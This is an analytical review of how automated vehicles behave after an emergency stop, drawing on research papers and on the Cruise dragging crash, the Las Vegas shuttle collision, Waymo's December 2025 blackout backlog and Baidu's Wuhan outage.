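*Automated vehicles*, an August 2026 paper by the engineers Wolfgang Kröger and Leon Brettin, argues that regulators and researchers have thought hard about how a car reaches its minimal risk condition but very little about what happens after that. The paper covers privately owned cars and starts with the reasons for stopping, because a car that has lost power needs different help from one that has come to a flooded road.

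Their list has 27 entries in three groups. The largest, with 17, covers failures while the car is within its operational design domain. It includes crashes, hardware and software faults, loss of power, passengers who interfere with the car, loss of the radio link, and changes on the road such as ice, fog or roadworks. Four entries concern the limits of the domain, for example when the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The remaining six are events the designers overlooked or underestimated, such as a hazard more severe than they had assumed.

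The groups overlap. A local fog bank is in the first group, but for many cars fog would be a limit of the operational design domain. A sensor fault is also in the first group, although "no reliable information" from the sensors is in the second. Kröger and Brettin do not claim that the list is complete or generally valid. The list also gives no frequencies, so an operator cannot learn from it which causes to expect most often.

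Once the car has stopped, the operator can leave it where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" to another place with reduced abilities. The best choice depends on where the car stopped and why.

| Where the car stopped | After a fault | At the limit of its domain, or after an unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | See whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether the trip can continue |
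| Motorway shoulder | Compare staying with rejoining traffic or limping to an exit | Stay, rejoin if the problem has passed, or accept the risk of limping to an exit |
| Lane on an urban or rural road | Move it aside, unless moving raises the risk | Move it aside slowly, unless this is too risky outside its domain |
| Side of an urban or rural road | Usually time to arrange a repair or removal | Usually time to wait; rejoin if the cause is gone and it is safe |

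Moving the car has its own risks. The operator's connection may drop halfway, leaving the car somewhere worse. Other drivers who have got used to a stationary car may be confused when it starts to move. Even if the car works perfectly and the heavy rain that stopped it on a motorway shoulder has ended, the operator may decide that pulling out into fast traffic is more dangerous than waiting.

The law limits the limping option in ways that the paper does not work through. Under the EU definition, the operator can ask the car to move at up to 6 km/h. That is fast enough to get from a lane to the shoulder, but reaching an exit two kilometers away would take 20 minutes. In Germany, a car that stopped because of a defect must normally be driven by hand, so an operator could not remotely send it to an exit unless the exception for cars that endanger traffic allows it. The paper also lists taking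 over control of the vehicle as an operator task, which the EU regulation forbids a remote intervention operator to do.

To see how such decisions might unfold, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of the causes, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Each tree starts from a cause, such as a failure of the internal power supply, and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. In most cases, the car could start its maneuver safely and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or its own design, so they asked whether someone outside should monitor the car continuously. Many branches ended with the car returning to the road for a while with a partly defective driving system.

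These results are exploratory. The branches have no probabilities, and a different group of experts might have drawn different trees. The results do show that "stopped" is often an intermediate state and that someone has to make several more decisions before the car is out of the way.

The paper mainly argues that the rules hardly help with those decisions. It finds no detailed specifications for leaving a minimal risk condition in EU, German, Swiss or American rules, or in the main safety standards, and "no information at all" about a car whose fault persists. This criticism seems fair for the EU rules, which leave the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual, but it goes too far for Germany. The German ordinance specifies what happens to a car with a lasting defect, and it gives priority to clearing the road when the car is a danger. But it provides no way to compare the risks,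 so a supervisor has no guidance on how to judge whether a car on a narrow shoulder is dangerous enough to move, or on what to do if moving it is dangerous too.

Kröger and Brettin discuss this last case, in which an operator may find both staying and moving unacceptable and may have legal problems either way. One remedy they suggest is to shrink the operational design domain, so that a car may drive only where it could also stop at an acceptable risk. This would rule out, for instance, a long tunnel with no shoulder, even if the car could easily drive through it. An engineer or regulator with months to consider the decision would then make it instead of an operator under time pressure, but the cars would be barred from many useful roads.

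### Remote driving needs a car that can stop alone

A person driving the car from a distance can cope with situations that the automated driving system cannot. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, by Brettin and three colleagues, explains why remote driving can get around these problems only if the car can also stop safely by itself.

In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through and hands back control at the far end. If the link fails partway through, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated driving system is in a place it was not designed for. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Using the automated system as a backup here poses a dilemma, because the car didn't need the operator if the system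 can handle the site, and if it can't, there is no reason to trust it with an emergency stop there.

The manufacturer can install a second modem, but it can't guarantee the connection because it doesn't control the cell towers or how many other people are using them. Simply braking when the signal disappears isn't safe either. In an earlier study, Brettin and other colleagues simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted. A rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a human would, and they judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions. According to BSI Flex 1886, a straight-line stop is "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

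This also matters for the German rule that a car must enter a minimal risk condition when its link breaks. A car whose automated system is working within its domain can look for a good place to stop, but one that is relying on the supervisor because it has reached a limit may not be able to. The Act also requires a car to enter a minimal risk condition when it reaches a limit, and Brettin and colleagues find it unclear how this fits with continuing to drive under remote guidance.

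They propose giving remote operation its own operational design domain, limited to conditions in which the car can still perform a minimal risk maneuver without the link. A dedicated onboard system would perform only this maneuver. For example, a car might drive itself on a dry highway, be driven by a remote operator in rain, and be unable to stop safely by itself in snow. Regulators could then permit the car in summer but not in winter. The quality of the link would still affect whether the car could continue its trip, but the safety of the stop would no longer depend on it.

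The paper acknowledges a drawback to the proposal. A system that can always bring the car to a safe stop with nobody to take over is in effect a Level 4 system, and companies often turn to remote driving because Level 4 is hard to build. The proposal also depends on detecting when the car leaves the permitted domain. So far it is a concept with a worked example and has not been tested. One of the four authors works for Vay, which develops and operates remotely driven vehicles, although the paper's conclusion limits what such companies can promise.

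Germany has allowed remotely driven cars under a separate ordinance since 2025. The ordinance requires a function that brings the car to a minimal risk condition, but does not specify in detail how that function must work. It also treats delay in the link as the distance the car travels without control while data are in transit. At 80 km/h, the car travels about 5.6 meters during a quarter-second delay.

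### The hardest cases with the least information

All of these rules rely on a person to handle what the machine could not. Kröger and Brettin call this paradoxical, because developers built automated driving to remove human error and then gave humans the situations in which error is most likely. After hours with nothing to do, an operator may have to understand a complicated scene immediately, possibly on a night shift and with other cars waiting. The operator sees the scene mainly through the stopped car's sensors, which may be what failed. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes "rather likely", though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

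Selecting and training operators carefully is one answer, and the German requirements are demanding. Kröger and Brettin add that companies with control centers, such as Waymo for driverless taxis and Aurora for trucks, could usefully share what they have learned. But training, an engineering degree and shared lessons help little if the operator cannot see what is next to the car.

The limits German law puts on the supervisor's task are a better reply. The supervisor usually judges a maneuver that the car has proposed while standing still, and has no duty to approve it if the data do not permit a judgment. The car must reject an instruction that would endanger someone. This works well at the side of a quiet street, where the supervisor can refuse and send a mechanic, but refusing leaves the passengers in danger if the car is in a motorway lane. The two checks are also not fully independent,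 because a broken sensor that misses a motorcyclist could lead the car to propose a dangerous maneuver and the supervisor to approve it.

One could instead improve the car until it needs less help. Kröger and Brettin think that an automated driving system could eventually check its own condition and plan most of its return to traffic. They recommend spare components of different designs, because identical ones can fail together, as the nuclear industry has found with safety systems. But they expect added cost and complexity, and some remaining uncertainty whatever the design. They consider both remote operators and people who can go to the car indispensable in the early years of such cars.

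In this arrangement, the person at the roadside best answers the objection, because they can see the motorcyclist without relying on the car. They are also the slowest to respond, since a mechanic may need half an hour to reach a car that is blocking a lane, while a supervisor can respond in seconds.

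## Cruise in San Francisco and a shuttle in Las Vegas: moving or staying still at the wrong time

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped with her underneath. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) because its software was trying to pull over. The car had stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, so nobody could have checked the scene before it moved again.

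The fullest account comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and GM, and a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) released both documents, and neither is neutral. Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2024), says that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its annex is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two documents into a single timeline and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favorably as possible. The documents' admissions against Cruise are therefore more convincing than their defenses of it.

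### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. When the light changed, both cars drove across the intersection toward a crosswalk, where a woman was crossing against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car first touched her.

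| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and soon stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
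| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a degraded mode, and the car begins its final stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car could have gone much farther, because its program allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or one full block while looking for a place to pull over. It stopped early only because its monitoring detected a problem with the wheels. The software never recognized that a person was under the car.

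### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stay where they were after others, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the collision seemed.

The software wrongly registered a side impact. Exponent identified this as the root cause of the second movement, because the software treated a side impact as less severe and responded by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. The software located impacts using the positions of objects it had been tracking just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its roof-level view of her was mostly blocked, and the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. As a result, the tracking data placed her beside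 the car.

The software's mistake was to misjudge where she was. It had also stopped classifying her reliably as a pedestrian, but according to Exponent this did not affect the choice of response, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person.

The car's map also had an error. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to take it, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would have met its location requirement before it dragged her.

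Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this to show why engineers must also look for "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as designed but its design cannot handle the situation. A fallback that starts when a component fails does not help with this kind of error. After the collision, the car used an incorrect model of the scene to decide where to go. A software agent that tries to repair the damage from its own mistake could have the same problem if it has misunderstood what it did.

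A side camera showed the woman's lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Cruise emphasized that the Nissan had caused the crash, and the evidence supports this. The police found the Nissan's driver most at fault. Exponent argued that a reasonable human driver in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit the woman too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake from the car's speed, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts.

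A computer can react faster than that, though. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her entirely by requesting braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph in the remaining 21.5 feet requires an average deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², or somewhat more allowing for brake delay. Braking at that moment would have left no time to detect her, but if the car had responded to the Nissan hitting her, it would have had about two seconds to spare. That margin is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even with such a response.

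Koopman also criticizes what the car did earlier. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to reduce speed when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way.

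These criticisms matter for the first impact. The case against the second movement is stronger because the car did not need to react quickly, only to stay where it was.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise used contractors in Arizona for remote assistance. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second video of the collision. They were connected to its live video and audio within about five seconds, apparently with a slight delay, while it was still pulling over. In notes from interviews a Cruise employee held about a week later, one operator recalled seeing "ped flung onto hood of AV" and hearing bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

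Koopman concludes that the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. The notes support only the weaker conclusion that the staff saw the collision and the movement, and do not establish that anyone realized at the time that the woman was still underneath. Quinn Emanuel could not determine whether anyone had, because one of the two operators declined an interview and the other did not reply.

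Even an operator who fully understood the situation could have done little. The car began its final stop less than a second after the five-second mark, and a remote stop would have made little difference unless it reached the car before then. To prevent the dragging, the car would have had to wait for a person before it moved.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could have prevented the dragging. In his longer analysis, Koopman adds that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the car.

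That is a demanding standard for a car that cannot detect what is underneath it, and in practice it would often mean waiting for someone to arrive. A car that had only touched a traffic cone would block the lane while it waited. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. But the live connection took only seconds this time, so a short wait would have barely delayed traffic.

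More seriously, the person might approve an unsafe move. Cruise first rated the crash as minor, reportedly because the remote staff had described it that way. An operator who thought the collision was minor might have let the car pull over. Requiring a supervisor to examine the cause of a stop, as Germany does, would help, but the German rule applies when a car leaves a minimal risk condition, and the Cruise car was still on its way to one. A rule for this case would have to apply to any stop after a collision, however brief.

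A bystander called the emergency services, and crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash. Nobody at Cruise appears to have called them. The crews told the remote staff several times to keep the car where it was so that they could free the woman safely.

### The recall

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. The company said that its update to the collision detection system would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but its filing does not describe the new rule. The update may have made the cars stay put after more kinds of collision, or it may only have made them better at recognizing a frontal impact. If it only improved recognition, the car would still depend on correctly locating the person it had hit.

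In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. If such crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is

$$1-e^{-5/10}\approx 39\% \quad\text{or}\quad 1-e^{-5/100}\approx 5\%,$$

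at the high and low ends of Cruise's estimate respectively. One crash is weak evidence, but it fits the more pessimistic end better. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, had reportedly called the crash an "edge case" the day after it happened, when he and the chief operating officer decided not to take the fleet off the road. At one crash in 10 million miles, a service that drove 100 million miles a year would expect ten.

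### What Cruise disclosed and what it cost

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. An engineer had worked it out from the remote assistance data at 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the road hours earlier, but this information did not reach the company's leaders in time to shape their response.

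Cruise met several regulators that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and then wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. In a fourth meeting, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, the video played without trouble, and officials immediately asked why the car had moved again.

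The company was less open with journalists. It showed them a video that ended at the impact, and its press staff kept telling them that the car had stopped completely right afterward, even though members of the team knew this was wrong. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In its instructions, NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but some employees thought the reports needed to cover only the collision.

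Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm did not interview the regulators, so this finding rests mainly on Cruise's documents and its employees' memories.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said it acted because the car's behavior raised doubts about how Cruise vehicles would respond to incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

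Cruise offered $75,000 to settle a case brought by the California Public Utilities Commission, which imposed a penalty of $112,500. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a federal criminal case over a false report. These sums were small compared with the loss of the business. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) traces a chain of events from the crash and the incomplete report to GM's decision to shut Cruise down.

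NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. The Cruise car had taken evasive action in all five. The recall dealt only with how the car responded after a collision, which is a separate ability from avoiding one.

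### The shuttle that stayed where it was

Six years earlier, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas made the opposite error and stayed still at the wrong time. On 8 November 2017, its first day of public service, it was carrying seven passengers and an attendant when it came up behind a delivery truck reversing into an alley. The shuttle stopped, but the truck kept reversing and hit it. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles remained in service.

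The shuttle had followed its program. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), its sensors detected the truck at 45 meters and tracked it continuously. The shuttle started slowing at 30 meters. It was programmed to stop 3 meters from any obstacle in its path, and had almost stopped when the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. It then stood still for 11 seconds while the people inside waved at the truck driver.

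A human driver would probably have sounded the horn or, if the road behind was clear, backed up. Eleven seconds is enough to reverse several meters at walking pace. But the shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the attendant needed a handheld controller to drive it or sound its horn. The controller was stored in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. The attendant considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and the operating company did not intend that mode for emergencies.

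Remote staff could not have moved the shuttle either. The manufacturer, Navya, could watch live video from its control center in France. Remote driving was technically possible, but Navya did not use it because the network delay made it unsafe.

The NTSB attributed the collision to the truck driver, who had backed up expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. It said the attendant's inability to take manual control quickly contributed. Afterward, the operating company told attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip. This made it easier for them to intervene, but did not change how the shuttle behaved on its own.

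The 3-meter rule works for a parked car, because the distance stays the same after the shuttle stops, but not for an obstacle moving toward the shuttle. The shuttle tracked the truck the whole time but had no maneuver for getting out of the way. The Cruise car had such a maneuver and used it without detecting that someone was underneath. Koopman's rule of waiting for a person would have protected the woman in San Francisco, but it would not have helped the shuttle, which already had a person on board.

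A rule based on whether the vehicle has made contact with anything would have given the right result in both cases. After a collision with a possible pedestrian, the vehicle would stay still until a person had checked the scene. If there had been no contact, it could back away from an approaching vehicle, provided it could detect a clear path. But this rule would be dangerous to apply everywhere, because a car that has hit something on a railroad crossing or in a fast motorway lane may be in more danger if it stays. Someone would then have only seconds to weigh the risk to a person who might be under the car against the risk to everyone inside it.

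### When the braking does the harm

Both of these cases concern what a vehicle does after it stops, but stopping can also injure people. In February 2020, a driverless shuttle made by the French company EasyMile braked suddenly in Columbus, Ohio, while traveling at about 7 mph (11 km/h). A passenger fell from her seat and was injured, although the shuttle had not hit anything. NHTSA then suspended passenger service on EasyMile's shuttles across the United States.

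An abrupt stop can be worse for shuttle passengers than for people in a car, who normally wear seat belts. The Las Vegas shuttle had room for four people to stand, and three of its seats had no belts. The usual deceleration limit of 4 m/s² in UN Regulation No. 157 is meant for cars whose driver is belted in.

At low speed, braking more gently adds little to the stopping distance. From 7 mph, a shuttle stops in about 1.2 meters if it brakes at 4 m/s² and about 2.4 meters if it brakes at 2 m/s². Unless something is very close ahead, the shuttle has room for the extra 1.2 meters. But before choosing how hard to brake, its software must determine whether the obstacle is real and how near it is, which is difficult.

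People outside the vehicle can be at risk too. According to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), Cruise recalled software in 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 because it could make them brake unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist approached from behind. Braking then increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

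## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: a fleet waiting for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many of the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, some of them in the middle. Fortune reported that one resident saw five of them crowding the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

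During the blackout, too many Waymo cars were waiting for a person at the same time, whereas the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had moved without waiting for a person to check the scene.

### Why the cars stopped

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, that a car may still ask a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. A car that has asked for confirmation stays where it is until an assistant answers, according to Waymo (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

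A backlog is enough to explain the stops, even if every car followed its instructions and the assistants answered as fast as they could. Before Waymo explained this, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts suspected the blackout had cut the cellular link between the cars and the assistants. Poor reception may have made matters worse.

According to the timeline in Waymo's filing, the company detected the first dark signals at about noon. It says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., it began calling cars back to its depots because some of its own buildings had lost power. Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55. It resumed most of the service the next day.

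The city's records suggest the trouble began earlier. Emergency dispatchers were already calling Waymo's hotline at about 3 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

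Suspending the service ended new trips but did not remove the cars from the streets. A car on its way to a depot still had to pass dark signals and might have to request confirmation again. Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves, which would have spread out the requests. An operator withdrawing a whole fleet may therefore need help from assistants who are already overwhelmed.

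### What the numbers show

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported at least 63 retrievals. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

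Waymo objects that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. But the count also leaves out duration, so a two-minute stop counts the same as a two-hour one. At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The effect on traffic depends heavily on that missing figure. Suppose the stops lasted 20 minutes on average. If they were spread evenly over the eleven hours, about 48 cars would have been stopped at any moment. If they all fell between 5 and 8 p.m., it would have been about 177.

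### How a queue stops a fleet

An example with invented numbers shows how the backlog could form. Suppose an operator has 800 cars and 40 assistants, and each request for help takes an assistant 90 seconds. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour. Those 800 requests keep 20 assistants busy and leave 20 free.

Now a blackout makes each car request help after every 10 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 4,800 requests an hour, but 40 assistants can answer only 1,600. A queue forms, and it stops growing only because cars waiting in it do not send new requests.

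Let $N$ be the number of cars, $c$ the number of assistants, $s$ the minutes each request takes and $D$ the minutes a car drives between requests. When all the assistants are busy, each car gets an answer once every $Ns/c$ minutes. It spends $D$ of those minutes driving, so the average stop lasts

$$W = \frac{Ns}{c} - D = \frac{800 \times 1.5}{40} - 10 = 20 \text{ minutes}.$$

Each car is therefore stopped for 20 of every 30 minutes, so about 533 of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment. Only 40 of those are getting help. The table shows what happens if the operator changes one thing at a time.

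| Change | Average stop | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 533 |
| 80 assistants instead of 40 | 5 min | 267 |
| A request every 20 minutes of driving instead of 10 | 10 min | 267 |
| 400 cars instead of 800 | 5 min | 133 |

Even with twice as many assistants, a third of the fleet would be stopped. To eliminate the queue, the operator would need at least 105 assistants or would have to cut the fleet from 800 cars to about 300.

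The queue also builds with little warning. With 40 assistants, it starts to grow only when cars request help more often than about once every 28 minutes of driving. Until then, nearly every car gets a prompt answer. If the blackout pushed the whole fleet past that point at once, more than 300 cars would be stopped within ten minutes, so an operator who waited to see whether the problem would pass could lose the chance to prevent the backlog.

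The example produces 1,600 stops an hour, about as many as Waymo reported for the whole eleven hours in San Francisco. Waymo's cars must have asked for help less often than in the example, or its assistants answered faster, or the worst of the queue was brief. Waymo has not published the number of requests, so it is hard to tell which.

However, Waymo appears to have fewer assistants per car than the invented operator, which has one for every 20. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The worldwide figure is from February 2026 and does not show how many assistants were available to San Francisco on the night of the blackout.

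The problem for a regulator is that the invented operator looks well prepared on a normal day, when half of its assistants have nothing to do. A legal limit on cars per assistant would not solve this, because the ratio is the same before and during the blackout. A regulator would learn more by asking how many requests the operator could handle if every car in a district needed help at once. Anyone who runs many software agents and requires a person to approve their unusual steps should ask the same question, because an outage at one widely used website could make all the agents request approval at once.

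### Management or software?

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the surge in requests began, and by then some signals had been dark for nearly six hours. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and that the company took them off the road when he asked. In Waymo's defense, its cars had crossed many dark signals without much difficulty during the afternoon. But that was weak evidence that the evening would go as well, because a queue of requests stays short until the assistants can no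 longer keep up.

Software probably played a part too. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. A few dozen cars can ask a person about every doubtful junction without needing many assistants. With hundreds of cars, the company needs either many more assistants or cars that ask less often, and someone has to notice when the fleet has outgrown the original rule. In the example, doubling the staff leaves the same number of cars stopped as halving the frequency of requests.

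The number of successful crossings is a poor measure of this risk. A single car that handles almost every dark signal correctly would probably be ready for a blackout, but problems arise when hundreds of cars meet the same rare situation in the same hour. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event affects many units that would otherwise fail at different times. In San Francisco, the blackout darkened the signals, filled the streets with confused traffic and cut power to some of Waymo's own buildings.

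Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said that operators need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures and that the federal government should regulate them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she and Koopman called for extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, which could damage roads and cut communications while emergency crews need the streets clear. An operator could not then count on a working link or on tow trucks getting through.

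### Cars that block one another

The queue calculation assumes that a car can leave as soon as an assistant answers it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Walker Smith noticed that some stopped Waymo cars were blocking others. If three cars are waiting in one lane, an answer to the second or third is useless until the first has moved. Assistants who take requests in the order they arrive may spend their time on cars that cannot move, and their advice may be out of date by the time the way is clear.

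Walker Smith suggests that an operator may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car separately. He has also seen requests handled poorly elsewhere in the industry, which he warns can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. One remedy would be to rank requests by how many other vehicles each stopped car is holding up. Waymo told the supervisors in March that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, but the published summary of the hearing does not describe how Waymo ranks them.

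Most assistants can advise a car, but only a response team based in the United States can move a stopped one, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. If a car is stuck in a junction and advice does not help, far fewer than 70 people can move it.

Walker Smith also raises the possibility of a car rejecting every suggestion an assistant makes. German law requires a car to refuse a maneuver that would endanger someone. This is sensible for a single car, but during a blackout each refusal takes up an assistant's time and leaves the car where it was.

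Walker Smith also objects more generally to how such cars are classified. If a car pauses in an active lane to wait for an assistant, where a human driver would not pause, he thinks Level 3 is arguably a better description than Level 4. Such a pause would not meet the minimum standard he proposes for the minimal risk condition.

This seems right for a car that waits a long time. A careful driver might also pause for ten seconds at a dark junction, so it would be odd to call that a failure of the fallback. After several minutes, however, the car has in effect ended its trip in a place nobody chose for stopping, although its sensors, brakes and steering still work. Under Walker Smith's earlier distinction, such a car is expected to stop outside the active lane.

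A time limit would deal with much of this. A car that had waited, say, one minute for an answer could park before the junction instead of crossing, if it could find a space. Pulling over might be the wrong choice, as it was for the Cruise car, but here there has been no collision and the car can detect its surroundings. A car already in the middle of the junction would have fewer options. The filing's list of improvements does not include such a limit.

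### What Waymo changed

Waymo's first change lets staff mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there expect dark signals and ask about them less often. The company has also set up internal alerts that warn staff when requests about signals suddenly increase. In the terms of the example, the first measure lengthens the driving time between requests, and the second gives the operator a chance to withdraw cars before the queue gets long.

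Both measures make sense, though the first has a drawback. Waymo introduced the confirmations because its software was sometimes uncertain whether a car should cross, and fewer confirmations leave more of those decisions to the software. Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. Little is lost if this almost never happened, but if it happened regularly, the update reduces blocked junctions at some added risk of a collision.

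Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the rulemaking to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet and are tested in exercises with city agencies. The city has the better argument, because the update deals with dark signals and the next event may have a different cause. Waymo could fix each cause after it has happened once, but a plan for clearing the streets would help whatever had stopped the cars.

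U.S. Senator Edward Markey published a report on remote assistance on 31 March 2026. It described a "patchwork of safety practices" across the industry (Senator Markey's office, 2026), and he asked NHTSA to investigate.

### Fleets that lost their connection

That evening, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

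Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and the trip, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. He could have opened the door, but stayed inside because of the fast-moving traffic. The police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

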